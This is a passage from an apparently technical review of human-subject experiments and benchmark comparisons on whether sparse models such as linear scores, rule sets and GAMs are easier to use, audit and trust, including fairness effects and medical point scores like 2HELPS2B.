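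That comparison changes both the number of features and their visibility, so it is weak evidence about sparsity alone. The price estimates are more informative. People who saw all eight coefficients made larger errors than the other three groups who had a model, which suggests that showing people a long formula makes their estimates somewhat less accurate. The researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing the data, but they found the same pattern in both experiments.

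### Catching the model's mistakes

The last two apartments in each test had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model adds \$350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how few people live there, so it overpriced them. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it at about \$1.5 million, including \$700,000 for the second and third bathrooms.

People who saw the model's coefficients stayed closer to its inflated price than people who didn't, even though seeing the coefficient for bathrooms should have made the mistake easier to catch. The effect was small in the first experiment and somewhat larger in the second. It was not clear for a less extreme apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. For that apartment, people without a model came closer to the true price than people with one.

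In the third experiment, 1,000 new people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ the revised one and $m$ the model's prediction. A weight of 1 means the person adopted the prediction, and a weight of 0 means they ignored it. The weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. This time, people who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the overpriced apartments.

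Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why the harm disappeared. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate while looking at their guess of the model's prediction. Those who could simulate the model well were therefore looking at a number that was too high, which may have pulled their estimate up. The other possible reason was information overload. People busy with the coefficients may not have noticed that the apartment was odd, whereas anyone who had already priced it unaided would have had a chance to notice.

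The fourth experiment, with 800 people, distinguished between these explanations. Participants didn't have to guess the model's prediction, so they had no guess of their own on the screen to mislead them. Everyone had the two-feature model. Half also saw a red message next to each odd apartment saying that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated prices, by about 0.37 standard deviations for the apartment above and 0.35 for an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. They hadn't made any earlier guesses of their own, so those can't explain the gap. With the message, the gap fell to zero for the first apartment and to about 0.16 for the second, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People who saw the coefficients evidently had trouble noticing that something was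 odd, but could correct the model once they knew.

This fits the overload explanation but doesn't test it directly, because nobody varied the amount of information within the visible formula. The drop for the second apartment is also small enough to be chance, and two coefficients and a constant seem like too little information to overload people. It seems at least as likely that a visible sum draws people's attention to the arithmetic and away from the apartment.

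Making the model smaller would probably not have helped people catch mistakes. The researchers left the eight-feature model out of the fourth experiment because the number of features had not seemed to make much difference to this. Warning people helped, as did making them commit to their own estimate first.

### Telling a good model from a bad one

An auditor may have to judge whether a whole model is good, as well as spot individual bad predictions. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested this judgment with 796 people on the same website. They trained some models on Airbnb listings from New York and others on listings from Los Angeles, then used both to predict New York prices. The Los Angeles models did worse. In each of ten trials, a person saw one model of each kind applied to a listing, with a bar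 chart of the most important features, and picked the one they thought would be more accurate in the real world.

The charts showed between 1 and 19 features. The number of features had no detectable effect on how often people chose correctly (logistic regression coefficient 0.02, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06). Dinu and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that ease of simulation is a good proxy for interpretability.

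The result is weaker evidence against sparsity than it looks. If the coefficient is the effect of one extra bar, then going from 1 bar to 19 could change someone's chance of a correct answer from 50% to anywhere between about 37% and 75%. The charts also hid features without removing them from the model, so a chart with three bars could belong to a model with 19 or more features.

The bigger problem is that people could hardly do the task at all. Some of them saw bars of random length, as a placebo:

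| Source of the bars | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 54.8% |
| Linear model with a ridge penalty | 50.9% |
| Linear model with a lasso penalty | 54.2% |
| SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features | 61.6% |

The coefficients of the two linear models were no more useful than random numbers. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with the placebo went against the instructions and chose the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them. That rule gives the right answer in five of the ten trials for one version of the data and six of ten for the other, which is close to the 49.5% and 60.2% that people with the placebo got right. If many of the other participants followed the same rule, the number of bars could not have mattered much to them.

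### What makes rules slow to use

In the apartment experiments, people saw either two coefficients or eight. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, varied several kinds of complexity separately, using decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules that apply independently. The rules described what aliens like to eat in various situations, or which drugs treat their symptoms. People had no prior knowledge of what aliens eat, so they had to rely on the rules.

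They wrote the rules by hand and varied:

- the number of lines (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each line's conclusion (2 or 5)
- the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5), which were combinations of conditions that either had a name and a separate definition or appeared written out within the rules
- how often the facts of the case came up in the rules (2 to 5 times)

Each person answered three kinds of questions. For simulation questions, they said what the rules recommended for a given alien. For verification questions, they said whether a suggested meal or drug agreed with the rules. For counterfactual questions, they said whether that verdict would change if one fact about the alien were different.

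These are the average changes in response time, in seconds, among people who answered correctly:

| Change | Drugs | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in the conclusions | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Counterfactual question instead of simulation (line-length experiment) | 21.0 | 13.7 |

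New concepts slowed people most. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added only 8 or 9. After correction for the large number of tests, the effects of length were significant in only one of the two settings, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which one. Repetition had no significant effect in either. Some programs for fitting decision sets reduce repetition by penalising rules that overlap. Lage and colleagues suggest that the designers of these programs should worry more about length and new concepts.

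People took longer over the harder rules, but none of these kinds of complexity significantly affected their accuracy. That may be because Lage and colleagues told them to put accuracy before speed and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 people recruited. With ten lines and people who are good at logic, a longer model added only a few seconds. The experiment didn't test whether that would still be true with fifty lines, or with the people it excluded.

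The order of the effects was much the same for all three types of question. Asking a counterfactual question instead of a simulation question added as much time as 14 to 18 extra lines. In the experiment on length, it also cut the odds of a correct answer to about a quarter or a fifth of those for a simulation question. Auditors ask similar questions when they check whether a different race or gender would have changed a decision, so a result about how easily people simulate a model may make auditing look easier than it is.

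People took longer with named concepts than with the same conditions written out in full, which Lage and colleagues did not expect. A familiar name would let readers treat the conditions as a single chunk, but the participants had only just seen the names and had to look up each definition. A cardiologist who reads "heart failure" in a rule doesn't have to do this, so named concepts could well help specialists who already use them.

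### Fewer curves and simpler curves

The studies described so far vary the number of items a person has to read. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) also varies the shape of each item. Its method simplifies a generalized additive model (GAM) until reading it takes no more effort than the designer chooses to allow. This makes the study the closest test of sparsity and limited flexibility together.

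They measure effort in visual chunks. A chunk is a stretch of curve between two points where it changes direction, so a curve that rises, falls and rises again has three. A feature whose effect is a straight line can have its own chart or be a single bar in a shared bar chart. The total load is

$$\text{load} \propto V + \alpha L + \beta B$$

where $V$ is the number of chunks in all the curves, $L$ the number of straight lines with their own charts and $B$ the number of bars.

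To find the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, Abdul and colleagues timed 305 people as they studied charts of a model of house prices. Each person saw one of 27 versions, with 4, 8 or 12 features and different proportions of curves, lines and bars. They knew that the charts would disappear and that questions would follow. The reading time $t$ fitted the equation

$$\log t = 0.385\,N - 0.073\,V + 0.071\,L + 0.049\,B + \dots$$

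where $N$ is the number of curves and the dots stand for a constant and for control variables such as age. The equation explained about a third of the variation in reading time.

The minus sign in front of $V$ is awkward for the theory because it means that, among versions with the same number of curves, people spent less time on those with more chunks. But in this experiment, versions with more curves almost always had more chunks too, so Abdul and colleagues replaced $N$ with $0.293\,V$, which gives a positive weight of 0.039 per chunk. That is reasonable for predicting how long people will spend on similar charts, but it doesn't show that bends slow people down, because the weight reflects the effect of adding a whole curve with its usual three or four chunks.

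The published weights also seem to contain a mistake. Relative to one chunk, the coefficients give a straight line a weight of 1.8 and a bar a weight of 1.2. The paper lists the bar's weight as 0.686, which appears to be relative to a straight line instead.

The fitting method ranks the features by how informative each is about the outcome and drops the weakest. It then fits straight lines to the remaining features whose effects are closest to linear, and smooth curves to the others, with a penalty on roughness. Repeating this with different numbers of dropped and straightened features produces a set of models that differ in load and accuracy, and the designer picks one. On two of four datasets, some of these models were about as accurate as a full GAM, with a load as low as a sparse linear model's. On another, accuracy fell steadily as the load decreased.

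In the main study, 398 new people passed a chart-reading test and then each saw one of three models of Boston house prices. These were a sparse linear model drawn as bars, a simplified GAM with a few curves and some bars, and a full GAM with a chart for each feature. Abdul and colleagues chose a simplified GAM that did unusually well on both accuracy and cognitive load, so this was a favourable test of their method. People studied the charts, redrew some of them from memory, and then used the charts to answer questions about how much the price would change if a feature changed.

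| Task | Sparse linear model | Simplified GAM | Full GAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent studying the charts | Shorter | Shorter | Longest |
| Redrawing the charts from memory | Better | Better | Worst |
| Working out the effect of a change | Worst | Middle | Best |

There was no significant difference in how much effort people reported or how well they could match a chart to its feature. The paper contradicts itself on how easy people found the models to understand.

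So the two models that were easiest to remember were harder to use than the full GAM. The type of chart, rather than sparsity, may be the reason. People can read two heights off a curve and subtract, but with a bar they have to multiply the coefficient by the size of the change. Several complained about the arithmetic, and one said that the bars "relied on me doing a large portion of the math". A fairer test would draw every straight effect as a line. In this study, the number of features, the shape of their effects and the type of chart all changed at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

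Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, looked at shape alone. They showed 57 people single GAM curves with the labels removed, drawn from a set of 144, and asked how much mental effort each one took on a scale from 1 to 9. The best predictor was the number of kinks, meaning the peaks and troughs in the curve:

$$\text{effort} = 1.724 + 1.377\,\ln(1 + \text{kinks})$$

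The first kink adds almost a whole point, while the twelfth adds about a tenth of one. A curve with 4 kinks gets 3.9, one with 6 gets 4.4 and one with 50 gets 7.1. A modeller therefore gains very little by simplifying a curve from 50 kinks to 40, but a lot by going from two to none. The formula also treats any curve that only rises as having no kinks, even if it climbs in twenty steps.

The formula explains 86.4% of the variation in ratings averaged over at least a dozen people, but individuals are less predictable. When people had to say which of two curves took more effort, they chose the one with more kinks 75% of the time and the one with fewer 16% of the time. In the remaining cases, both curves had the same number of kinks. Kruschel and colleagues also report, in what they call a preliminary analysis, that more people misread values from the curves that the formula rates as harder.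 Reading a GAM involves putting several curves together, which nobody in this study had to do.

Interactions between features also make a model harder to read, because a reader can no longer take the curves one at a time. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports a test with 25 people of models that replace joint charts for pairs of features with several curves for one feature, each of which applies under a stated condition. People answered more questions correctly with the conditional curves than with a GAM that had interactions. But they always worked with the conditional curves first, after a warm-up, and saw the GAM on only one dataset. The result is at best a hint that more curves can be easier to read than fewer curves that depend on each other.

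### When people prefer the longer rule

Being able to use a model is different from finding it convincing. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, showed 258 people pairs of rules and asked which was more plausible. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, and the long rule was that it is edible if it has a broad gill, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. The researchers chose pairs that covered similar numbers of cases, so that the long rule would not be better supported by the data.

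| Topic | Pairs of rules | Correlation between length and plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 0.05 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | −0.01 |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 |

People preferred longer rules for cities and mushrooms, and had no clear preference between longer and shorter rules for the other two topics.

Part of the preference seems to come from a misunderstanding. In ordinary speech, "friends and colleagues" usually includes people who are only one or the other, whereas a rule with "and" applies only if every condition holds. Someone who reads "and" the ordinary way will think a longer rule covers more cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with people who had passed a test on the logical meaning of "and". The correlation vanished for cities (−0.03), but for mushrooms it only fell to 0.28. The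 test may also have selected more careful people, so understanding "and" correctly may not account for the whole drop.

In another experiment, which used only the film rules, people were told how often each rule was right and how many films it covered. They favoured rules with a higher success rate but ignored the number of films. In one pair, a rule about English-language films was right for 52% of 995 films, and a longer one about English-language films from 2010 was right for 53% of 55. With only 55 films, the extra percentage point is meaningless. Since adding conditions tends to raise the success rate and reduce the number of cases, people who judge rules this way will often favour long rules that fit noise.

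Fürnkranz and colleagues also review earlier studies with conflicting results. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that people answered questions about larger models less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence. In a study by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), 100 students compared models and considered larger ones easier to understand when the topic was employment contracts, but smaller ones easier when it was contact lenses. The researchers attributed this to the students knowing less about contact lenses. In a study by Kononenko (1993), medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred a display that gave a weight to every feature.

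Experiments that give people a task with a right answer tend to find that smaller models are easier or quicker to use, while those that ask for an opinion often find that people like larger ones, particularly on topics they know something about. This difference could explain most of the conflicting results. But an opinion can also point to a possible flaw in the model, as when a sleep specialist objects that a short rule omits snoring. None of these studies checked whether the models that people found too short were missing anything important.

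How simple something looks also depends on its arrangement. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) showed 73 people pairs of equally good solutions to a puzzle about packing items into bins, and asked them to choose the one that was easier to understand. People preferred solutions that listed items in order of size and that resembled the result of an obvious packing method. They also preferred bins with simple contents, but this mattered less. The puzzle is not a predictive model, but if the same holds for models, sorting the rows of a score sensibly may help a reader as much as deleting a row.

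### What the experiments leave out

Most of the participants were members of the public doing a short paid task, and in several studies they were unrepresentative of the public. Abdul and colleagues turned away more than three quarters of those who attempted their surveys, mainly for failing the chart-reading test. Their results therefore apply to people who read charts well, and are weak evidence about the average loan applicant or an experienced specialist. Specialists might manage far more components than these participants, since they already know what most of the features mean.

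The experiments also used small models. They compared two features with eight, or two lines with ten, so their results are little help in deciding whether to cut a model from 50 terms to 20.

Recent experiments have mostly left these gaps open, because they vary what people see alongside a prediction rather than the size of the model. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports no significant difference in accuracy among 288 people given different forms of AI assistance, though people relied on the AI more, and reported less mental effort, when its stated confidence was high. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compares six ways of supporting a decision, such as text, pictures and questions, and finds effects on accuracy that range from a clear improvement to almost nothing. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*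 (2025) comes closer to the question of length, with a breast cancer tool that gave either no explanation or increasingly detailed ones. It favours short explanations that stick to relevant information, but such explanations can accompany a model of any size.

Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, some researchers now use language models as stand-ins for participants. The stand-in has to predict another model's output with the help of an explanation, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) shows that on several datasets it scored above 0.7 without one. On film reviews, its answers matched the true label nearly every time, whatever the prompt contained. It could score well by giving the right answer, because the model it had to simulate was usually right too. Hiding the names of the categories prevents this shortcut.

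Someone who knows the housing market can guess an accurate model's prediction without understanding the model. Lage and colleagues prevented this in their experiments by using aliens, about whom participants had no outside knowledge. But this also made auditing impossible, because participants would need outside knowledge to notice that a rule about an alien's medicine was medically absurd.

None of these experiments properly tested auditing. A proper test would plant the same flaw, such as a coefficient with the wrong sign, in a sparse and a dense model, give both to people who know the subject, and measure how many find it and how long they take. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came closest to such an audit when they designed their own test. They saw from the coefficients that \$350,000 per bathroom would be far too much for a small apartment, and built the odd cases around it. They remark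 that this would have been harder with a black box. Unlike their participants, they knew how linear models go wrong, had plenty of time, and were looking for a mistake.

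## Comparisons of sparse and dense models fitted to the same data

Even a careful auditor can't use a model's charts to find a problem they don't show. Researchers can study which problems appear in the charts by fitting sparse and dense models to the same records and comparing the results, which doesn't require recruiting anyone.

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) compared nine ways of fitting a GAM on ten datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The datasets had 457 to 284,807 cases and 6 to 57 features. Six were medical, and the others concerned income, credit card fraud, customers who cancel a subscription, and reoffending.

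The main comparison is between the ordinary explainable boosting machine, which corrects each feature's curve in turn, and a greedy version, which always makes whichever correction reduces the error most. In the greedy version, a few strong features get most of the corrections and weak ones may get almost none.

To measure sparsity, Chang and colleagues removed all the curves from each fitted model and added them back one at a time, most useful first. They plotted the remaining error at each step, scaled to be 100 with no curves and 0 with all of them, and defined feature density as the average height of this plot. If four features are equally useful, the error falls from 100 to 75, 50, 25 and then 0, and the density is 50%. If the first feature removes most of the error, so that it falls from 100 to 10, 5, 2 and then 0, the density is 17%.

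They also measured data fidelity, or how well the curves match real patterns in the data. This differs from faithfulness because a GAM's charts always describe the model correctly, even when the model is wrong about the world. In one test, they fitted a GAM to real data, treated its curves as the truth, generated new outcomes from them, and checked how closely each method recovered the curves. They repeated this with five kinds of GAM as the truth and kept each method's worst score, on a scale where the best method gets 100 and the worst gets 0.

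| Method | Average AUC | Feature density (%) | Worst-case fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting machine, features in turn | 0.866 | 20.4 | 38.1 |
| Boosting machine, greedy | 0.862 | 16.2 | 22.8 |
| XGBoost, limited to one feature per tree | 0.866 | 18.8 | 52.2 |
| Smooth splines | 0.865 | 19.3 | 35.1 |
| Step functions with a fused penalty | 0.864 | 17.2 | 53.8 |
| Logistic regression | 0.853 | 19.4 | 20.3 |

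The first five methods were almost equally accurate, but their charts could contradict each other. On records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, collected to study the COMPAS tool, the greedy machine's chart for race was nearly flat, while the spline model showed large differences between races. The step functions showed no effect of a defendant's length of stay, but in the spline model risk rose steeply with it. These three models had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of them over the others.

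Sparsity did not determine fidelity either. The greedy machine was the sparsest and had poor fidelity, but the step functions were nearly as sparse and had the best fidelity.

Chang and colleagues recommend boosted trees and rank the ordinary boosting machine narrowly ahead of XGBoost overall. But one of the six properties in that ranking is high feature density, and without it XGBoost comes first by a clear margin. The case for the densest model therefore depends on whether density is desirable, which they argue mainly on grounds of fairness.

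### How race can drop out of a formula

Suppose a city has two groups of equal size, A and B. In past records, belonging to group A adds 1 point of risk and living in the north adds 2. 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north. A model with both features recovers the 1-point and 2-point effects. The best model with only one feature uses the address and gives everyone 0.2 points, plus 2.6 to people in the north.

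| Person | Two features | One feature |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, north | 3 | 2.8 |
| Group A, south | 1 | 0.2 |
| Group B, north | 2 | 2.8 |
| Group B, south | 0 | 0.2 |

The one-feature model has no term for group, but 0.6 of the 2.6 points it gives for living in the north come from group membership, because most people there belong to group A. On average it gives group A 1.56 points more than group B, and an auditor who looked only for a group term would miss this difference. The model is also wrong by 0.8 points for anyone who lives where most people belong to the other group.

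This is the danger Chang and colleagues see in the greedy machine's flat chart for race. They consider the denser model better at revealing possible bias, which is probably right for someone who reads charts. But the denser model isn't necessarily fairer. In the example, the model with both features separates the groups by 2.2 points, more than the sparse one does. An auditor who knows each person's group can find either gap by comparing average scores, without reading the formula.

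Sparse models sometimes keep a sensitive feature, and it is easy to see when they do. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) shows a six-feature point score for predicting credit card default, in which one row gives 2 points for being female.

### Losses in small groups

A sparse model may also predict badly for small groups, since a term that helps only a few hundred people barely reduces the total logistic loss. To check for this, Chang and colleagues compared the two boosting machines group by group on the COMPAS data and on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict high incomes.

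| Data and group | People | Loss, in turn | Loss, greedy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, everyone | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.49% |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 | +0.72% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | −0.02% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.48% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.26% |
| Adult, everyone | 32,561 | 0.265 | 0.279 | +5.27% |
| White | 27,816 | 0.277 | 0.291 | +5.17% |
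| Indian/Eskimo | 311 | 0.204 | 0.219 | +7.13% |
| "Other" | 271 | 0.137 | 0.164 | +19.05% |
| Men | 21,790 | 0.321 | 0.336 | +4.78% |
| Women | 10,771 | 0.152 | 0.163 | +7.39% |

The figures for Asian and Native American defendants are very weak evidence because each test set, with 15% of the data, contained only about five Asian defendants and one or two Native Americans. The whole 6.48% increase in loss for Asian defendants could come from one person if the predicted probability of that person's true outcome fell from 63% to 54%. Chang and colleagues averaged over five runs but gave no margins of error for the groups. Removing sex from the ordinary machine lowered the loss for Native Americans by 5.32%, which shows how easily this figure changes.

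The Adult data are better, with about 40 people from "Other" in each test set, but the percentages exaggerate the differences between groups. Women's loss rose by less than men's (0.011 against 0.015), and its percentage increase was larger only because it was lower to begin with. The rise for "Other" still stands out at 0.027, about twice the overall 0.014.

A missing race effect can explain only part of this. When Chang and colleagues removed race from the ordinary machine, the loss for "Other" rose by 1.04%, a small fraction of 19.05%. For the Indian/Eskimo group it rose by 5.61%, most of the difference between the two machines. The greedy machine fits the Adult data worse for everyone, so some of the harm to small groups probably has little to do with hidden race effects.

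### Whether greedy fitting is a fair test of sparsity

The greedy machine has no limit on its number of features. It ends up sparse because fitting stops when held-out accuracy stops improving, before weak features have received many corrections. In the example of the two groups, a greedy method that fitted the address first would leave a gap of 0.64 points for group membership to explain. If it ran long enough, it would fit that gap too. An exact method capped at two features would recover both effects in full, but one capped at a single feature would leave out group membership however long it ran.

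The greedy boosting machine was also not especially sparse on Adult, where it caused the most extra loss in small groups. Its feature density was 22.6%, compared with 21.1% for the step functions and 20.5% for the splines. If sparsity caused the extra loss, those two models should show it too, but Chang and colleagues reported group losses only for versions of the boosting machine. Their results are therefore good evidence about greedy boosting but only indirect evidence about explicit limits on size.

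Langlade and colleagues built point scores with an explicit cap on the number of nonzero coefficients. Among all the scores that were accurate enough, they used an exact solver to find the ones that most favoured each group. A score was accurate enough if its error was at most a fifth of the way from the best score's error to the error of always predicting the more common outcome. They measured the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions.

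On the credit card data, the gap between men and women could range from −0.236 to 0.137 with 15 coefficients, and from −0.176 to 0.053 with nine. The nine-coefficient limit ruled out the most biased scores in both directions but still allowed a score with no gap. On Adult, however, every sufficiently accurate score with fewer than 20 coefficients predicted high incomes more often for men than for women. On COMPAS, scores with five coefficients predicted reoffending at least 18.7 percentage points more often for African-Americans.

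These results support the worry that a strict cap can leave no fair option, but they depend on the measure of fairness. Men in the Adult data did have higher incomes, so predicting high incomes at equal rates for men and women conflicts with accuracy. When Langlade and colleagues compared only people who truly had high incomes, sparse scores could favour women. Their training sets also had only 500 people. They call discrimination against women "certifiably inevitable" for models of the credit card data with nine coefficients and a stricter accuracy requirement, but the most favourable gap they found for women averaged −0.009, with a standard deviation of 0.108 across five samples, so it could easily have had the opposite sign.

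### What smooth curves hide

Limits on flexibility can hide problems as well. Chang and colleagues also fitted models that predict death in intensive care, using 24,508 records from the MIMIC-II dataset. One feature, the PF ratio, measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen from the air into the blood. Doctors usually don't measure it in healthier patients, and someone preparing the data had filled in the missing values with the average, 332.

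The boosting machine and the step functions both show a sharp drop in risk at 332, where all these healthier patients are. A spline can't drop so suddenly, so its curve is distorted from 300 to 600 and underestimates the risk for patients in that range. An auditor needs to see the drop, because a model that has it will treat a sick patient with a measured ratio of 332 like someone who was too well to be tested. The spline chart looks more plausible and gives her no reason to look for a problem.

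M-GAM, the additive model that doesn't fill in missing values, would show the low risk under "not measured" rather than as a dip in the curve. McTavish and colleagues, who developed M-GAM, also prove that filling in every missing value correctly can lower the best achievable accuracy, because it removes the information that a doctor saw no need for the test.

In the boosted trees, risk dips near blood pressure readings of 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute the dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively once their readings pass these round numbers. Neither the splines nor the step functions show the dips. The step functions probably lack them because the fused penalty flattens small jumps. But in the tests with known curves, the boosted trees showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225 even when the true curve was smooth. The fitting method may therefore have produced part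 of the pattern, and an auditor can't tell how much from a chart alone.

One way to check a suspicious jump is to see whether other good models have it. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, found a deep dip near a PF ratio of 330 in a sparse step-shaped model of the same intensive-care data. They sampled 10,000 near-best models and found a downward jump there in 7,012 of them and an upward jump in some of the others. Only about three of the 24,508 patients (0.012%) fell within that step, so the curve's shape there had almost no effect on the loss. Three people can hardly be all the patients without a measurement, so this may not be the dip that Chang and colleagues explained.

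A step that remains in a model after selection can still be misleading. *FlagGAM* (2026) presents a method that builds additive models from simple rules, and warns that these rules may reflect bias or measurement artefacts. It advises against treating them as diagnostic thresholds unless experts in the field have checked them.

### What dense models hide

Dense models can obscure an effect by dividing it among correlated features. If race, postcode and first language are closely correlated, a dense model may give each of them a third of the same effect. The chart for race then shows a third of the true size, and with ten such features every chart might look harmless. A sparse model that kept only race would show the whole effect in one chart.

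Which of several correlated features a sparse model keeps may be due to chance. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes how boosted trees choose among correlated features based on tiny numerical differences, and how the chosen feature then tends to accumulate credit. Changing the random seed can change the features' importance ranking while the predictions stay almost the same.

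*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) measures this using SHAP values to rank the features of boosted trees. In a breast cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98. Their order in the ranking reversed 48% of the time between pairs of models trained with different seeds, about as often as expected by chance. In artificial data with groups of features correlated at 0.9, reversals were just as common within a group but happened less than 2% of the time between groups. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that the size of the nuclei matters, but not about whether perimeter or area matters more.

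Interactions can also make two models with identical predictions appear to describe different effects. Suppose that risk is 1 for people who both smoke and drink, and 0 for everyone else. One model has a single interaction term, worth 1 when both are true. Another gives 1 point for smoking, 1 for drinking and −1 for doing either or both. The scores always match, but a reader might conclude from the first model that neither habit matters alone, and from the second that each is harmful and the interaction is protective.

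*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) shows how to convert such models into one standard form. The method subtracts each row's and column's average from the interaction table and adds it to the single-feature curves, repeating this until every average is zero. If all four combinations are equally common, both models become a constant of 0.25, plus 0.25 for each habit a person has, minus 0.25 for each they lack, and an interaction of 0.25 when they have both habits or neither and −0.25 when they have only one. The predictions don't change, but the standard form depends on how common each combination is, so two hospitals with the same model could get different charts.

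### Later benchmarks of accuracy and stability

Chang and colleagues used ten datasets, while *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods on 216. It tested nine methods for numerical outcomes and seven for yes-or-no outcomes. For numerical outcomes, the explainable boosting machine ranked first. The lasso was not significantly less accurate than ordinary linear regression, so dropping features did little to reduce accuracy, but both ranked near the bottom.

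Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was not significantly different in accuracy from the boosting machine overall, but its ranking fell as datasets grew. The formulas stayed short even when there was enough data to support longer ones, and Billa and colleagues suspect that the rule for choosing among them penalised length too heavily. For yes-or-no outcomes, the boosting machine did slightly better, and most other methods, including optimal sparse trees, were hard to tell apart. Methods that search for small models took much longer to train.

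Other recent comparisons suggest that moderate sparsity reduces accuracy slightly and extreme sparsity reduces it more. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the average AUC of compact rule-based models across 40 datasets was 0.006 to 0.014 lower than that of the boosting machine and two kinds of boosted trees. *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026) varies the number of terms in a model of daily asthma visits, with 83 candidate terms. Models with fewer than ten terms were less accurate than a simple linear baseline, and adding terms beyond about 40 brought smaller gains. This result comes from one dataset, but 40 terms is far more than a model printed on a card would use.

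The choice between small trees and rule lists seems to matter less. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) compares the two on 13 datasets, with models allowed to decline to answer some cases. When both answered the same share of cases, there was no evidence that their accuracy differed.

Smooth curves can also be more accurate than the older results suggest. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new spline-based model with interactions ranked in the top third on a large benchmark, against about 30 other methods. Hidden artefacts remain a worry, because splines had the accuracy that most overstated their fidelity among the methods Chang and colleagues compared.

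Stability has had less attention. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) trained models on 100 random splits of each dataset and checked whether the ten most important features stayed the same. Their measure takes the share of features that two ranked lists have in common in the top one, the top two, and so on, and averages these shares. If the top three features are A, B, C in one run and B, A, C in another, the shares are 0, 1 and 1, and the stability is 0.67.

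Simple models did not reliably produce more stable feature rankings. On average, the most stable rankings came from random forests, which combine many trees and are not sparse. On one genetic dataset, a forest's rankings scored above 0.9 for stability when Gan and colleagues measured importance by shuffling each feature, while every other method scored below 0.3. More accurate models did not have more stable rankings either. Gan and colleagues compared types of model but did not vary the number of terms within a type, so their results don't show whether a five-term lasso is less stable than a fifty-term one.

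*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports more encouraging results for its conditional curves. For 77% of 376 features, all five refits agreed on whether the feature needed more than one curve, and for 71% they agreed on the complete set of conditions. The test was fairly easy, because any two refits shared three quarters of their training data and a feature that never needed a second curve counted as full agreement.

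## Point scores used in hospitals and courts

Comparisons of models on stored records leave out the people who fill in a score and act on the result. Hospitals and courts have used short scores for years, so their experience shows how well such scores work in practice. That experience is weaker evidence about sparsity itself, because a short score usually differs from the alternatives in other ways, such as having a public formula.

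### A seizure score with six items

Critically ill patients can have seizures without any visible movement. Doctors detect these with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, but monitoring someone for days is expensive. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, used RiskSLIM, the exact method for fitting whole-number scores, to estimate who is at risk. The name of their score, 2HELPS2B, is a mnemonic for its items:

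| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Any of three patterns: lateralized periodic discharges, lateralized rhythmic delta activity, or bilateral independent periodic discharges | 1 |
| Sporadic epileptiform discharges (isolated spikes or sharp waves) | 1 |
| A periodic or rhythmic pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |
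| Any earlier seizure | 1 |

The published risks match the formula

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,3-s}}$$

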